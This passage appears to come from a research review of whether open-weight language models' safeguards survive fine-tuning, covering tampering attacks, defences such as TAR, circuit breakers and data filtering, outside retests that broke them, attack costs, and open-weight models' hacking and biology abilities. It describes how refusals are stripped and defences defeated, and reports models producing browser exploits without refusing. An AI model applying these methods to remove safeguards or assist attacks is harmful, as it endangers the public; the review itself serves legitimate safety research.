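The second grader's scores were more lenient throughout but showed the same contrast between the Llama and Qwen families. The two graders' scores differed more on defences. CRL appeared useless under the main grader and slightly helpful under the second, which also scored the published TAR model at only 0.41. The measured strength of a defence therefore depends partly on the grader, but both sets of scores show that ordinary models are easy to tamper with.

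Choosing the highest score from 40 trials also favours trials that the grader happened to score too high. This probably inflates the scores a little, but it can't explain most of the rise in a model that refused nearly everything beforehand.

### What very large models change

Size makes tampering more expensive mainly because the model has to fit in memory. If memory use grows in proportion to model size, then based on Hu and colleagues' figures for GPT-3, fine-tuning a model with 700 billion weights would take about 4.8 terabytes, or 1.4 terabytes with the low-rank method. A server with eight of Nvidia's H100 chips has 0.64 terabytes. Dombrowski and colleagues' software can tamper with models of up to about 300 billion weights on one such server, but it can't split a larger model across several servers. Tampering with larger models takes more hardware and the skill to make the machines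 work together.

GLM-5.3 is probably above it. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* says the model uses the same base as GLM-5.2, with about 700 billion weights. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* gives a figure of 320 billion, but it may describe a different version. Vonk writes that the model needs data-centre hardware.

Anthropic's edit took about 2,200 hours of processor time, which cost about $4,400 at roughly $2 an hour. Anthropic estimated that an experienced team would need about 600 hours, or $1,200, so much of the original cost may have gone on working out how to do it. A criminal group could afford either amount, although the expense would deter a curious teenager.

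Cost may be a bigger obstacle for people who test safeguards than for attackers, who can stop after their first success. If each trial on GLM-5.3 cost $1,200, a search of 40 trials would cost $48,000 for one kind of tampering, and a benchmark with nine kinds would cost $432,000.

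## Can safeguards be built to survive fine-tuning?

Developers can make a safeguard last longer under fine-tuning, but nobody has built one that holds against a skilled, persistent attacker. Some researchers train the finished model so that later tampering is less effective. Others leave dangerous knowledge out of the pretraining data, so that removing the model's safeguards exposes less of it. Filtering has the better record, but only for biology and in fairly small models, and a group of researchers disputed even that in October 2026.

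### Training against simulated tampering

*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) introduced TAR, the best-known method of training a model to resist tampering. TAR starts with an ordinary safeguard. For dangerous knowledge, this was a form of unlearning, which is training meant to make a model lose something it already knows.

TAR then repeats a cycle 750 times. It takes the current weights and fine-tunes them for 64 steps, as an attacker would. It measures how much dangerous knowledge the attacked version shows. Then it goes back to the weights from before the attack and adjusts them so that the same attack would have achieved less. In symbols, it looks for weights $\theta$ that minimise

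$$\lambda_{\text{TR}}\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\mathcal{A}}\big[L_{\text{TR}}(a(\theta))\big] + \lambda_{\text{retain}}\,L_{\text{retain}}(\theta).$$

Here $a$ is an attack drawn from a set $\mathcal{A}$, and $a(\theta)$ is the weights after that attack. $L_{\text{TR}}$ is high when the attack has worked. The two $\lambda$s set how much resistance counts against ordinary ability, which the second term protects:

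$$L_{\text{retain}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[L_{\text{LM}}(\theta,x) + \lVert h_\theta(x)-h_{\theta_0}(x)\rVert^2\big].$$

For harmless text $x$, $L_{\text{LM}}$ is the usual loss for predicting the next word. The other part penalises changes in the model's internal activity $h$ since the start of this stage, when the weights were $\theta_0$.

The difficult part is working out how a change in $\theta$ would alter the outcome of 64 further updates. TAR simplifies this by writing $a(\theta) = \theta + \delta$ and treating $\delta$, the change in weights caused by the attack, as fixed. This makes the calculation practical, but in a real attack $\delta$ would depend on the starting weights.

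The choice of $L_{\text{TR}}$ also mattered. When Tamirisa and colleagues used it to maximize the attacker's loss, the model learned to make that loss spike in the first few steps of the attack, after which the attacker quickly recovered. They had more success rewarding the model for staying uncertain about the next word of dangerous text, which held the simulated attacker back throughout the attack.

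They tested the result on Llama-3-8B-Instruct with WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions on expert knowledge close to, but not directly about, weapons and hacking. Guessing scores 25%. RMU is an earlier unlearning method. The figures after tampering are averages over up to 26 kinds of fine-tuning.

| Subject | No defence | RMU, before tampering | RMU, after | TAR, before tampering | TAR, after |
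|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 70.5 | 31.2 | 64.9 | 28.1 | 35.2 |
| Chemistry | 47.8 | 27.5 | 46.0 | 28.4 | 27.1 |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4 | 29.5 | 42.2 | 23.6 | 28.6 |

Fine-tuning undid nearly all of RMU's unlearning but, on average, little of TAR's. TAR also lowered accuracy on unrelated subjects by 10.6 percentage points. It was much less effective at preserving refusals. After tampering, jailbreaks worked 63.9% of the time on the TAR model and 72.5% on the ordinary model.

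Averaging over 26 attacks also makes a defence look stronger than it is, because a real attacker would use whichever attack worked best. Tamirisa and colleagues acknowledge that TAR's resistance to low-rank fine-tuning was uneven.

Other defences work directly on a model's internal activity. Representation noising trains the model so that its activity on harmful questions and answers resembles random noise, layer by layer. Circuit breakers preserve the activity on harmless text but push the activity on harmful text until it is at right angles to its original direction, so that later layers can no longer use it. Both methods are meant to keep the model from producing a coherent harmful answer, rather than to make it refuse.

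Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, describe a more aggressive defence called SEAM, which is meant to make a model destroy itself under harmful fine-tuning. Let $g_h$ be the gradient of the loss on harmful examples, meaning the direction in which that loss rises fastest, and $g_b$ the same for ordinary tasks. A small training step of size $\eta$ on harmful data moves the weights by $-\eta g_h$, which changes the loss on ordinary tasks by about

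$$-\eta\, g_h \cdot g_b.$$

SEAM trains the model so that the gradient from harmful data, $g_h$, and the gradient from benign data, $g_b$, point in opposite directions. Their dot product $g_h \cdot g_b$ is then negative, so a fine-tuning step that makes the model better at harmful answers also makes it worse at benign tasks.

Defences against fine-tuning can also fail against methods that involve no training, as Kuo and colleagues found and *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* (2026) argues. Kuo and colleagues propose ART, an extra training objective that developers can add to an existing defence. ART cut the success of the methods they tested by 10% to 20%, so most of the problem remains.

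### What outside testers found

In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2024), researchers at Princeton and Google retested the published TAR and representation-noising models. They used only the kinds of attack that the developers said they had defended against, and at first they used the developers' own code. Their main change was to run each attack five times, with the training examples in a different random order each time.

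This was enough to break both defences. With representation noising, the most harmful of five runs was about as harmful as the undefended model at two of the three settings Qi and colleagues tried. With TAR, Tamirisa and colleagues had reported that two of the three retested attacks failed completely and the third recovered about 45% accuracy in biology. In the retests, the best of five runs exceeded 60% accuracy for each attack. The original figures fell within the range that Qi and colleagues found, so the developers' results were real, but they had reported too few runs.

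The tests also showed that TAR had hidden some knowledge without removing it. The first published version scored about 25% in the benchmark's standard format, no better than guessing, but more than 45% when the testers asked the same questions in the model's normal chat format. TAR's developers then released a second version after finding biology texts in the data meant to preserve harmless abilities.

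The new version no longer had this weakness, but it often produced gibberish when asked questions like "What is microbiology?" It scored 5% on school mathematics problems, compared with 74% for the original model, and 21% on a programming test, compared with 55%. It also gave harmful answers to 19% of one set of dangerous requests, up from 4%, perhaps because the extra training had eroded the original refusals. Hossain and colleagues later tested TAR's model and also found it badly weakened.

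Qi and colleagues traced part of TAR's resistance to the start of fine-tuning, when updates to the defended model became so large that they ruined it. Once the researchers stabilized the training, the attack worked reliably. TAR had therefore made the model harder to train but had not removed its knowledge. According to Qi and colleagues, Tamirisa's group originally claimed resistance to as many as 5,000 steps of fine-tuning, while the current version of the group's paper claims resistance to hundreds.

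Casper and colleagues describe a similar gap across the field. They write that developers of defences often report resistance to fine-tuning on thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples, while outside testers have confirmed resistance to several hundred steps at most. Some of this gap may come from the different units, since one step usually processes many examples. At 32 examples per step, 300 steps would use 9,600 examples. But TAR's claimed resistance to 5,000 was measured in steps, and it did not hold up.

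The defenses did even worse in later tests. In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tried to restore biology knowledge to defended versions of a Llama model with eight billion weights. Domenic Rosati had led the work on representation noising, so he was partly testing his own method. At four of the five training speeds they tried, the model defended with representation noising was back above 60% accuracy within about 40 steps, and the one defended with TAR within about 130. TAR resisted only at the slowest speed, where accuracy was 31% after 510 steps.

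### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

One possible safeguard is to leave dangerous information out of the training data, so that the model never learns it and can't output it. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data without texts about dangerous biology.

The filter had two stages. The first checked each training document against a list of terms that a language model had extracted from 24,453 scientific documents on sensitive biology. Documents containing fewer than two of these terms, more than 90% of the total, were kept without further review. In the second stage, a small classifier determined which of the remaining documents to keep. The two stages together used less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the model.

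The stricter version skipped the classifier and dropped every flagged document, which removed about 8% of all documents in the main stage of pretraining and 9% in a shorter final stage. A less strict version used the classifier only in the final stage, where it dropped about 5% of documents. Both versions must have removed many harmless biology documents, but O'Brien and colleagues saw no loss of ability on unrelated subjects.

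The filtered models resisted tampering much better than models with circuit breakers. They held up through 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million word fragments of relevant scientific text, over ten times as much as earlier defences had survived. Fine-tuning on harmless text quickly defeated the circuit breakers but did not restore the filtered knowledge. This fits the explanation that refusals are easy to remove because the model still has the knowledge, whereas an attacker would have to teach a filtered model the biology.

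But the attacker can also put the missing knowledge in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions that a non-expert could answer using a summary of a particular paper. The filtered models did well when given that summary. Adding circuit breakers prevented this, but every defence failed when the researchers combined the summaries with fine-tuning.

How much this matters depends on who finds the right paper. O'Brien and colleagues point out that if a search tool can find it, a person could use the same tool without the model's help. Casper and colleagues suggest that a model ignorant of a subject might search badly, as human novices do compared with experts, but they knew of no test of this in large models. If they are right, filtering would still offer some protection when the model has web access. But a model can also help someone understand and apply a paper that they could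 find but not follow, so the open-book result is more worrying than the comparison with a search tool suggests.

Filtering training data seems to work for precise knowledge but not for general behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues also examined models that another group had trained on data with toxic and harmful text removed, and these did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than unfiltered ones. They think the difference arises because the details of a virus experiment appear in few documents, while being abusive or going along with a bad request takes no special facts. They also tried teaching models false biology, which didn't clearly improve on filtering and often raised the models' scores, possibly because the fake documents were close enough to real biology to help with guessing.

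The models in these experiments were weak even for their size and had no training as chatbots. The tests were multiple-choice, which is a poor measure of how well a model could help someone in a laboratory. On the original set of questions, always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, so O'Brien and colleagues removed the questions whose answers were easy to guess.

### Why filtering did little in gpt-oss

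A larger model gave a less encouraging result. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) report that OpenAI filtered hazardous biology out of the pretraining data for its open-weight gpt-oss models and cut several biology datasets roughly in half. They trained the larger gpt-oss model and o4-mini to stop refusing, then compared the two. o4-mini is a closed OpenAI model of similar general ability whose data had not been cut in the same way. The gpt-oss model was not noticeably worse at biology, though it should have been if the cuts had worked.

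This contradicts *Deep Ignorance* less directly than it seems to. Halving a dataset is a much weaker measure than removing every document with two suspicious terms. If 200 documents explain a technique, removing half of them still leaves 100 for the model to learn from. The two OpenAI models may also have differed in other ways that affected their biology scores. Casper and colleagues conclude that the results of filtering depend on the details, which developers rarely publish. They also say it is unclear whether larger models, which may need fewer examples to learn something, require stricter filters. That is the most important gap in the evidence, because the models that cause concern have around a hundred times as many weights as the ones O'Brien and colleagues trained.

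Hacking knowledge is harder to filter out of training data than dangerous biology because so much of it is ordinary programming. A developer can remove papers on making viruses more transmissible and still have a model that is useful to nearly all its customers. But exploiting a software flaw takes largely the same knowledge as finding and fixing it. Casper and colleagues list this overlap between attack and defence as an unsolved problem for filtering.

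The gpt-oss tests suggest another difficulty with filtering training data. When Wallace and colleagues trained the model on hacking exercises, its scores barely improved. It failed mostly because it managed its time badly, misused tools or gave up on promising approaches too soon, and seldom because it lacked security knowledge. Developers want to fix those faults because they also make a model worse at legitimate work. A model that gets better at long programming tasks will therefore probably get better at hacking too, even if its training data included no hacking manuals. Filtering would have done little to prevent what GLM-5.3 did to browsers a year later.

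### What mathematics can and cannot guarantee

Testing can show that a safeguard failed, but it can't show that no attack would succeed, because it covers only the attacks that somebody thought of. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* proposes tampering as a tougher test than prompting, but tampering tests have the same limit. A proof that a safeguard would withstand every attack would be better, and researchers looked for one in two 2026 papers.

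In the first, published in February, Rosati and colleagues studied how to make any further training slow. Training adjusts the weights in steps that reduce the loss, and the more sharply the loss curves, the smaller those steps must be. Suppose the loss curves with strength 1 in one direction and $L$ in another. To avoid overshooting in the steep direction, the step size must be about $1/L$, so each step covers only $1/L$ of the remaining distance in the gentle direction. With $L = 10{,}000$, it takes about 6,900 steps to get halfway. Better algorithms need fewer steps, but even for the best general method that uses only slopes, the guaranteed number of steps grows with $\sqrt{L}$.

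The SpecDef defence is designed to raise $L$. It enlarges certain parts of the weights and adds layers that cancel the effect on the model's answers, while making training extremely slow. Applying it to ten layers of the smaller gpt-oss model took less than 15 seconds.

The accompanying proof shows that an attacker who understands the defence can restore fast training with an amount of computation that grows only in proportion to the size of the model. The same is true of a broad class of methods that work by slowing training down. Rosati and colleagues therefore recommend such methods for preventing accidents, but think that stopping attackers requires a defence that doesn't amount to controlling the speed of training.

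Removing knowledge looks like the obvious candidate. In October, however, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, proved that it offers no guarantee by itself. A simplified version of their argument uses yes-or-no questions with correct answers $y = \pm 1$. Suppose that somewhere inside the model a feature $\phi(x) = \pm 1$ always matches the correct answer, and that the last layer outputs

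$$z = w\,\phi(x).$$

If the developer sets $w = 0$, the output is zero for every question and reveals nothing about the answers. If someone then trains the model on the loss $\tfrac{1}{2}(z-y)^2$ with a step size of 1, the first step changes $w$ from 0 to the average of $\phi(x)\,y$, which is 1. After this single update, the model answers every question correctly.

A filtered model doesn't have answers hidden in this way, but it has still learned a lot of permitted biology, and some of that may help it learn the forbidden part quickly. We can't tell how much training a model would need to answer a question just from knowing that it can't answer it today.

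The October paper also challenges *Deep Ignorance* using that study's own models. Rosati and colleagues made a change that needed little compute and altered how quickly the models learned without changing their answers. They then trained the models for 293 steps on biology questions. The table gives the percentage of questions the models answered correctly.

| Model | Questions used in training | New questions |
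|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 68.9 | 60.0 |
| Filtered | 58.5 | 45.3 |
| Filtered, changed to learn faster | 69.3 | 54.0 |
| Unfiltered, changed to learn more slowly | 61.5 | 42.7 |

After the change, the filtered model caught up on the questions it had been trained on. When slowed down, the unfiltered model looked as resistant as the filtered one, even though it had been trained on all the dangerous texts. Rosati and colleagues conclude that filtering may have "little to no tamper-resistance effect" once one allows for such changes.

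The results don't fully support that conclusion. On new questions, which test knowledge better than practised ones, the filtered model was still six points behind the unfiltered one. With only three runs of each and a spread of up to five points, the gap could be real or due to chance. O'Brien and colleagues also trained their models on scientific papers, while this test used questions, which may partly teach models how to take the exam. The experiment does show that slow recovery alone is poor evidence that the knowledge is missing. A longer test of the same kind, on a larger model, would be needed to settle whether filtering itself survives fine-tuning.

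The two proofs show that neither slowing training down nor measuring the information left in the model can guarantee a lasting safeguard, but they don't show that such a safeguard is impossible.

### What is a higher cost worth?

If a safeguard can only make an attack harder, it matters how it does so. Requiring more fine-tuning steps adds little expense, and anyone who has run 100 steps already has the equipment and code to run more. The 10,000-step attack on the filtered models took about 17 hours on two chips, or roughly $70 at $2 per chip-hour. Attacking a model 100 times larger would cost about $7,000 if the price grew in proportion to size. Casper and colleagues likewise note that thousands of steps may cost only tens of dollars.

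Good training data may be a bigger obstacle. WMDP's datasets and questions cost more than $200,000 to produce, and O'Brien and colleagues suggest that gathering suitable material could require tens of thousands of dollars and a lot of expert time from an attacker. This is the strongest argument for filtering, because a novice who needs a model's help with biology would struggle to supply the biology it lacks, whereas removing the safeguards from a model that already has the knowledge requires no biology. But nobody has measured how much data an attacker would need, or how good it would have to be.

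Also, if one attacker pays the cost and shares the result, others don't have to pay it. If a group spends $50,000 restoring a model's knowledge and 10,000 people download it, that is $5 per person. A safeguard that is expensive to remove works better against people who want to keep their plans private, and it may delay the first stripped copy.

A defence that works on average is worth having against accidental damage, provided it doesn't ruin the model. Filtering looks good by this standard, since the filtered models still lacked the filtered knowledge after ordinary fine-tuning. TAR looks poor because it leaves a model unable to explain microbiology, and few clinics would want such a model.

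Qi and colleagues compare testing these safeguards to rating safes. A TL-15 rating means that a safe withstood an expert with a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes, not that it is impossible to open. They want developers to describe their defences just as narrowly. A company that took the original claim that TAR withstood 5,000 steps of fine-tuning as a guarantee might have published a more dangerous model than it otherwise would have, and the safeguard would then have done more harm than good.

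## What harm can stripped models do, and are they being misused?

The best open-weight models can now break into weakly defended networks in tests, and they seldom refuse to try, so a hacker may not need a stripped copy. Evidence that AI helps people make biological weapons is weaker, partly because the work takes laboratory skill. The clearest misuse of altered models is the production of child sexual abuse imagery. Criminals also use open-weight models for hacking, but investigators can rarely tell whether those models had been stripped.

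### Marginal risk and the moving baseline

A model that gives dangerous advice adds little danger if the same advice is easy to find elsewhere. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, therefore focus on marginal risk, the risk a release adds beyond what people could already do with existing models and other tools. They recommend naming a specific threat, working out how serious it is and how well defences handle it without open models, and only then looking for evidence that open models make it worse. They also recommend considering how easily defenders could adapt, and stating the assumptions behind the assessment.

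Few of the studies available in 2024 had done all this. In two worked examples, Kapoor and colleagues judged that open models added little risk from the automated discovery of software flaws but considerable risk from fake sexual images of real people. The judgement about software flaws is now out of date because it depended on what models could do at the time.

The answer also depends on the baseline. Let $R(B)$ be the chance of some harm when people have the tools in set $B$. The marginal risk of releasing model $m$ is

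$$R(B \cup \{m\}) - R(B).$$

Once the developer has published $m$, it becomes part of $B$, and the next release starts from a higher baseline. If $B_0$ is the set before the first of $n$ releases and $B_n$ the set after the last, the marginal risks add up to

$$R(B_n) - R(B_0).$$

If an amateur's chance of carrying out some attack starts at 5% and ten releases each raise it by two percentage points, it ends at 25%, even though every developer can truthfully report a small marginal risk. A company deciding whether to publish one model has reason to compare it with what is already available, but a government that wants to know how much danger open releases have created needs to compare against a fixed date.

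The comparison also depends on timing. If a rival will publish an equally capable model in three months, releasing one now makes that capability available three months sooner. Closed models count toward the baseline only to the extent that people who want to misuse them can get past their safeguards.

### How far do open-weight models trail closed ones?

The capability gap gives a rough idea of how soon an ability now restricted by a closed model's safeguards will be available without them. AISI used two kinds of test for its July 2026 estimate that the gap in hacking is four to seven months.

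One test was a set of 70 short tasks, such as finding a software flaw or breaking a code. The easiest 18 suit someone with a technical background and little security experience, and the hardest eight require an expert with ten years of security experience. With five attempts at each task, GLM-5.2 matched closed models that were four months older at every level of difficulty. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched one that was five months older.

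The other test was The Last Ones, a simulated company network of about 20 machines. AISI thinks the full 32-step attack would take a human expert 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got as far on average as Claude Opus 4.5, which was just under seven months older. V4-Pro fell short of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not the best closed model of its time. The range of four to seven months therefore describes the leading open-weight model, and others can be further behind.

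AISI puts less weight on the network results because it has only a few such networks. It also can't always tell whether a model stalled because it lacked hacking skill or because it lost track of a long task. AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models, so the true gap may be a little smaller. For models released between January and September 2025, it had measured a gap of six to ten months.

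A model that lags behind the newest ones can still appeal to attackers if it is cheap. On tasks that both models solved every time, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and V4-Pro cost $0.28, so an attacker could make about 45 attempts with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus.

Kimi K3, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI launched in July, did better than GLM-5.2 but still looked far behind the top US models. AISI and CAISI tested it together before Moonshot published the weights. One test was ExploitBench, a set of 41 Chrome exploit tasks that CAISI had already given GLM-5.2. Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, reports that K3 scored 32.2%, while the top US models, which the institutes did not name, averaged 76.2%.

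UK AISI and CAISI's *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) also found K3 less capable than the US models. K3 never gained the ability to run its own code on the target, the most serious outcome, while the US models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks. On The Last Ones, a multi-step attack test, K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2 step 11 and the US models step 28.5. But K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, and its safeguards never stopped it from trying.

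UK AISI and CAISI switched off the US models' system-level safeguards for these tests. An ordinary customer would have got much less hacking help from the US models than the 76.2% figure suggests, so the comparison measures the models' ability rather than the help an attacker could have got from them at the time.

By December, open-weight models had improved again. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) covers three new simulated networks with stronger security than the earlier ones. *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reports that K3.1 Pro completed the attack on a small company network in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two. On a harder version, K3.1 Pro succeeded once and Mythos 5 came close. Neither could break into the hardest network, which two newer OpenAI models had compromised.

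Ten attempts are too few to rank the two models, because three successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. "Comparable" is still a fair description. Anthropic had allowed only approved organisations to use Mythos 5, which came out in June, about five months before Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights in early November. AISI concludes that the gap has broadly held since July, while the level of ability available to everyone has risen.

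### Why do the estimates differ?

Other groups' estimates range from two to seven months, and much of the variation comes from differences in what they measured. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a page of findings from a research group that tracks AI progress, lists gaps of about three months in general ability in October 2025, four months in May 2026, and seven months on a test of assembling furniture from photographs. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compared the length of tasks models can complete, measured by the time a person would need, and found a gap of about 4.4 months.

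| Source | What it compared | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability | 64 days at release, 93 days by December 3 |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability | 4 months on average |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of tasks | About 4.4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| AISI, December 2026 | Attacks on simulated networks | About 5 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

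The measured gap between open-weight and closed models also depends on the date chosen. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, compared each open-weight model with the first public closed model to match its score. For K3.1 Pro that was Claude Fable 5.1, which came out 64 days before K3.1 Pro's weights. No better open-weight model had appeared by December 3, 29 days after K3.1 Pro's release, so the gap had grown to 93 days. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

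The same effect probably explains why two groups disagreed about GLM-5.3. In September, CAISI put it about four months behind on hacking. In October, Barry reported a longer gap in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 scored 160 on Epoch's cyber index, between GPT-5.4 from March at 157 and GPT-5.5 from April at 162. The gap is four or five months if counted from those models to GLM-5.3's release in August, and six or seven if counted to mid-October. Mantell and Stewart also warn that some of the scores rest on only a few tests.

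Months and percentage points can tell different stories as well. Closed models improved so quickly at building exploits in the spring of 2026 that a model a few months behind could look hopeless on a chart of scores. In CAISI's earlier test on the same 41 flaws, GPT-5.5 scored 41% and Mythos Preview 57%, and both date from April. K3's 32.2% in July was therefore still short of the April level, but closer to it than to the 76.2% of the newest models. (GLM-5.2 scored 21% in that earlier test and 24% in the joint one, so a few points either way mean little.)

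Luck also affects the measured gap. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of the methods, points out that the first model to cross a threshold tends to be one that scored high by chance. Testers usually run more closed models than open-weight ones, which gives closed models more chances at a lucky early score and makes the gap look longer than it is. But Raschka counts only models that the public could use. Companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private, which would make the real gap longer.

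Hacking skill seems to lag behind general ability. K3.1 Pro was about two months behind on Raschka's index and about five months behind on AISI's networks. The Decoder suggests that distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs, may have caused K3's weakness at exploits. Anthropic's classifiers block advanced hacking requests, so a developer that trained on Claude's answers would collect few examples of advanced hacking. This explanation is plausible, and if it is right, system-level safeguards slow the spread of dangerous skills as well as their use. But nobody has shown that K3's training worked this way, and K3.1 Pro's results suggest that any such obstacle was temporary.

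### OpenAI's worst-case study of gpt-oss

Before OpenAI released its gpt-oss models in August 2025, Wallace and colleagues tried to find out how dangerous an attacker could make them. Their method, which they called malicious fine-tuning, removed the models' refusals and then trained them to be better at harmful work, because a well-funded attacker could do both.

In biology, they assembled tasks related to creating a biological threat and trained the model on them with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task many times and training strengthens whatever led to a good result. The model could browse the web during training, as an attacker's copy could. In cybersecurity, they trained it on capture-the-flag challenges, in which the player breaks into a deliberately vulnerable system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. The model could write and run code during these challenges.

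Wallace and colleagues then compared the maliciously trained gpt-oss with other models. It did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below its "High" threshold in both subjects. In biology, a model reaches that threshold if it can give a novice meaningful help to create a known threat. Compared with other open-weight models, gpt-oss might slightly increase what people could do in biology, but it did not substantially advance the frontier. These results contributed to the decision to publish the weights.

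OpenAI's case is stronger because it used both comparisons. The comparison with o3 is about absolute danger, so its result doesn't depend on what other open-weight models exist. Comparing the model with other open-weight models shows its marginal risk, and that test gets easier to pass as those models become more capable.

OpenAI judged its own product against its own threshold, but it had every tool it needed to push the model hard, and few criminals could train a model as well. The bigger weakness is that the study measured what the model could do in August 2025. The released weights can't be recalled, and people have since built better software for running AI agents, which lets a model do more than it could when it was released.

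Later measurements also complicate the claim about the frontier, at least for hacking. CAISI tested gpt-oss, without malicious training, alongside several other models. CVE-Bench measures whether a model can exploit known flaws in web applications, and Cybench is a set of capture-the-flag challenges. The scores are percentages.

| Model | CVE-Bench | Cybench |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1-0528 (May 2025) | 36.0 | 35.5 |
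| gpt-oss (August 2025) | 42.2 | 49.5 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking (November 2025) | 50.5 | 40.0 |
| GPT-5, closed (August 2025) | 65.6 | 73.5 |

The 14-point lead over DeepSeek's model on Cybench is hard to call marginal, although DeepSeek was not the only competitor releasing open-weight models. A model that many people can run and want to use may add more risk than a slightly better one that few people download. A month after release, Kimi K2 Thinking had less than 5% of the downloads that gpt-oss had at the same age.

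### What later models have changed

The finding that gpt-oss fell short of a closed model from the same year would be much less reassuring about today's open-weight models. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) tested GLM-5.3 on a realistic task. Mozilla publishes the code for Firefox security fixes shortly before the fixes reach users. During that time, anyone who can work out what a fix repairs also knows how to attack users who don't have it.

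GLM-5.3 produced a working attack on each of the six Firefox versions released between September 17 and October 26. A user only had to load a web page for the attacker to read a file from the user's computer. Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing and took less than 48 hours to produce, and the fastest took 12. The researchers described the task to the model as a security exercise, and neither Z.ai nor any other provider stopped them.

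The full cost was higher than $1,000. Ament and colleagues spent more than $100,000 on Firefox, including preliminary tests and a realistic environment to run them in, and about as much on Chrome, without success. The attacks on the most recent Firefox versions also relied on a second, previously unknown flaw, which the researchers reported and Mozilla fixed on October 27. The researchers draw no conclusion about whether open-weight models will help attackers more than defenders overall. Mozilla can shorten the delay before its fixes reach users, and the experiment is a good reason to do so.

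Nobody had stripped this copy of GLM-5.3. AISI likewise got K3.1 Pro to attack its networks without altering the model, and it never refused. Refusals in these models stop little hacking, so removing them adds less risk than it would in a subject where the models normally refuse.

Moonshot reduced the hacking data before it released K3.1 Pro's weights, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). Even if this weakened the model, it still did about as well as Mythos 5 on AISI's networks. This fits the earlier finding that hacking depends heavily on general programming skill.

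Martin reports that a successful attack with K3.1 Pro cost about $42. If that figure covers only the successful runs and failed runs cost the same, an attacker who succeeds three times in ten would spend about $140 for each network compromised. However, the simulated networks had no human defenders, and AISI cautions that the results do not show that the model could compromise a well-defended network. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) expects open-weight models to match today's best closed models in 2027.

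### Biology and laboratory skill

*Virology Capabilities Test* (Götting, Medeiros and colleagues, 2025) asked difficult questions about problems that come up in virology laboratories. Expert virologists averaged 22% on questions in their own fields, even with internet access, while OpenAI's o3 scored 44%. The Next Web cites SaferAI's finding that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, trailed the closed models GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 by only a few months on biology and hacking tasks.

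In a trial that Anthropic reported in May 2025, people drafted plans for acquiring biological weapons. Those with access to Claude Opus 4 scored about 2.5 times as high as those with only the internet. Anthropic released the model with stronger safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would give serious help.

But someone with a good plan still has to carry it out in the laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct test of this. The study randomly assigned 153 novices to use either AI models and the internet or the internet alone while attempting laboratory tasks that together resemble the process of building a virus from genetic material. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% in the internet-only group.

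AI may still have helped. About nine people in the whole trial finished, so the result could easily have gone the other way. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, and a later analysis estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial rules out a very large effect for novices using models from mid-2025, but not a moderate one, and models have improved a lot since.

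A novice's poor laboratory skills limit the risk, even if AI helps with planning. Suppose a novice has a 20% chance of producing a sound plan and a 5% chance of carrying it out, for an overall chance of 1%. If AI raises only the chance of a sound plan, to 60%, the overall chance triples but is still only 3%. For someone with a 50% chance of carrying out the plan, the same help would raise the overall chance from 10% to 30%. A stripped model might therefore matter most to people who are already competent in a laboratory but lack specialist knowledge, and the trial did not study such people.

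Removing refusals helps a misuser more in biology than in hacking, because developers of open-weight models have tried harder to train them to refuse dangerous biology questions, and those questions are easier to recognise. But the evidence on biology comes from tests and trials, almost none of which used stripped open-weight models. Anyone estimating how much a stripped model would help a misuser has to assume that removing refusals leaves its knowledge of biology intact, as it mostly does for general knowledge.

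### How many stripped models are there?

Transformer, a publication that covers AI policy, reported in November 2026 that more than 6,500 models on Hugging Face in July had tags indicating that their safeguards had been removed. People who want such a model evidently don't need to fine-tune one themselves.

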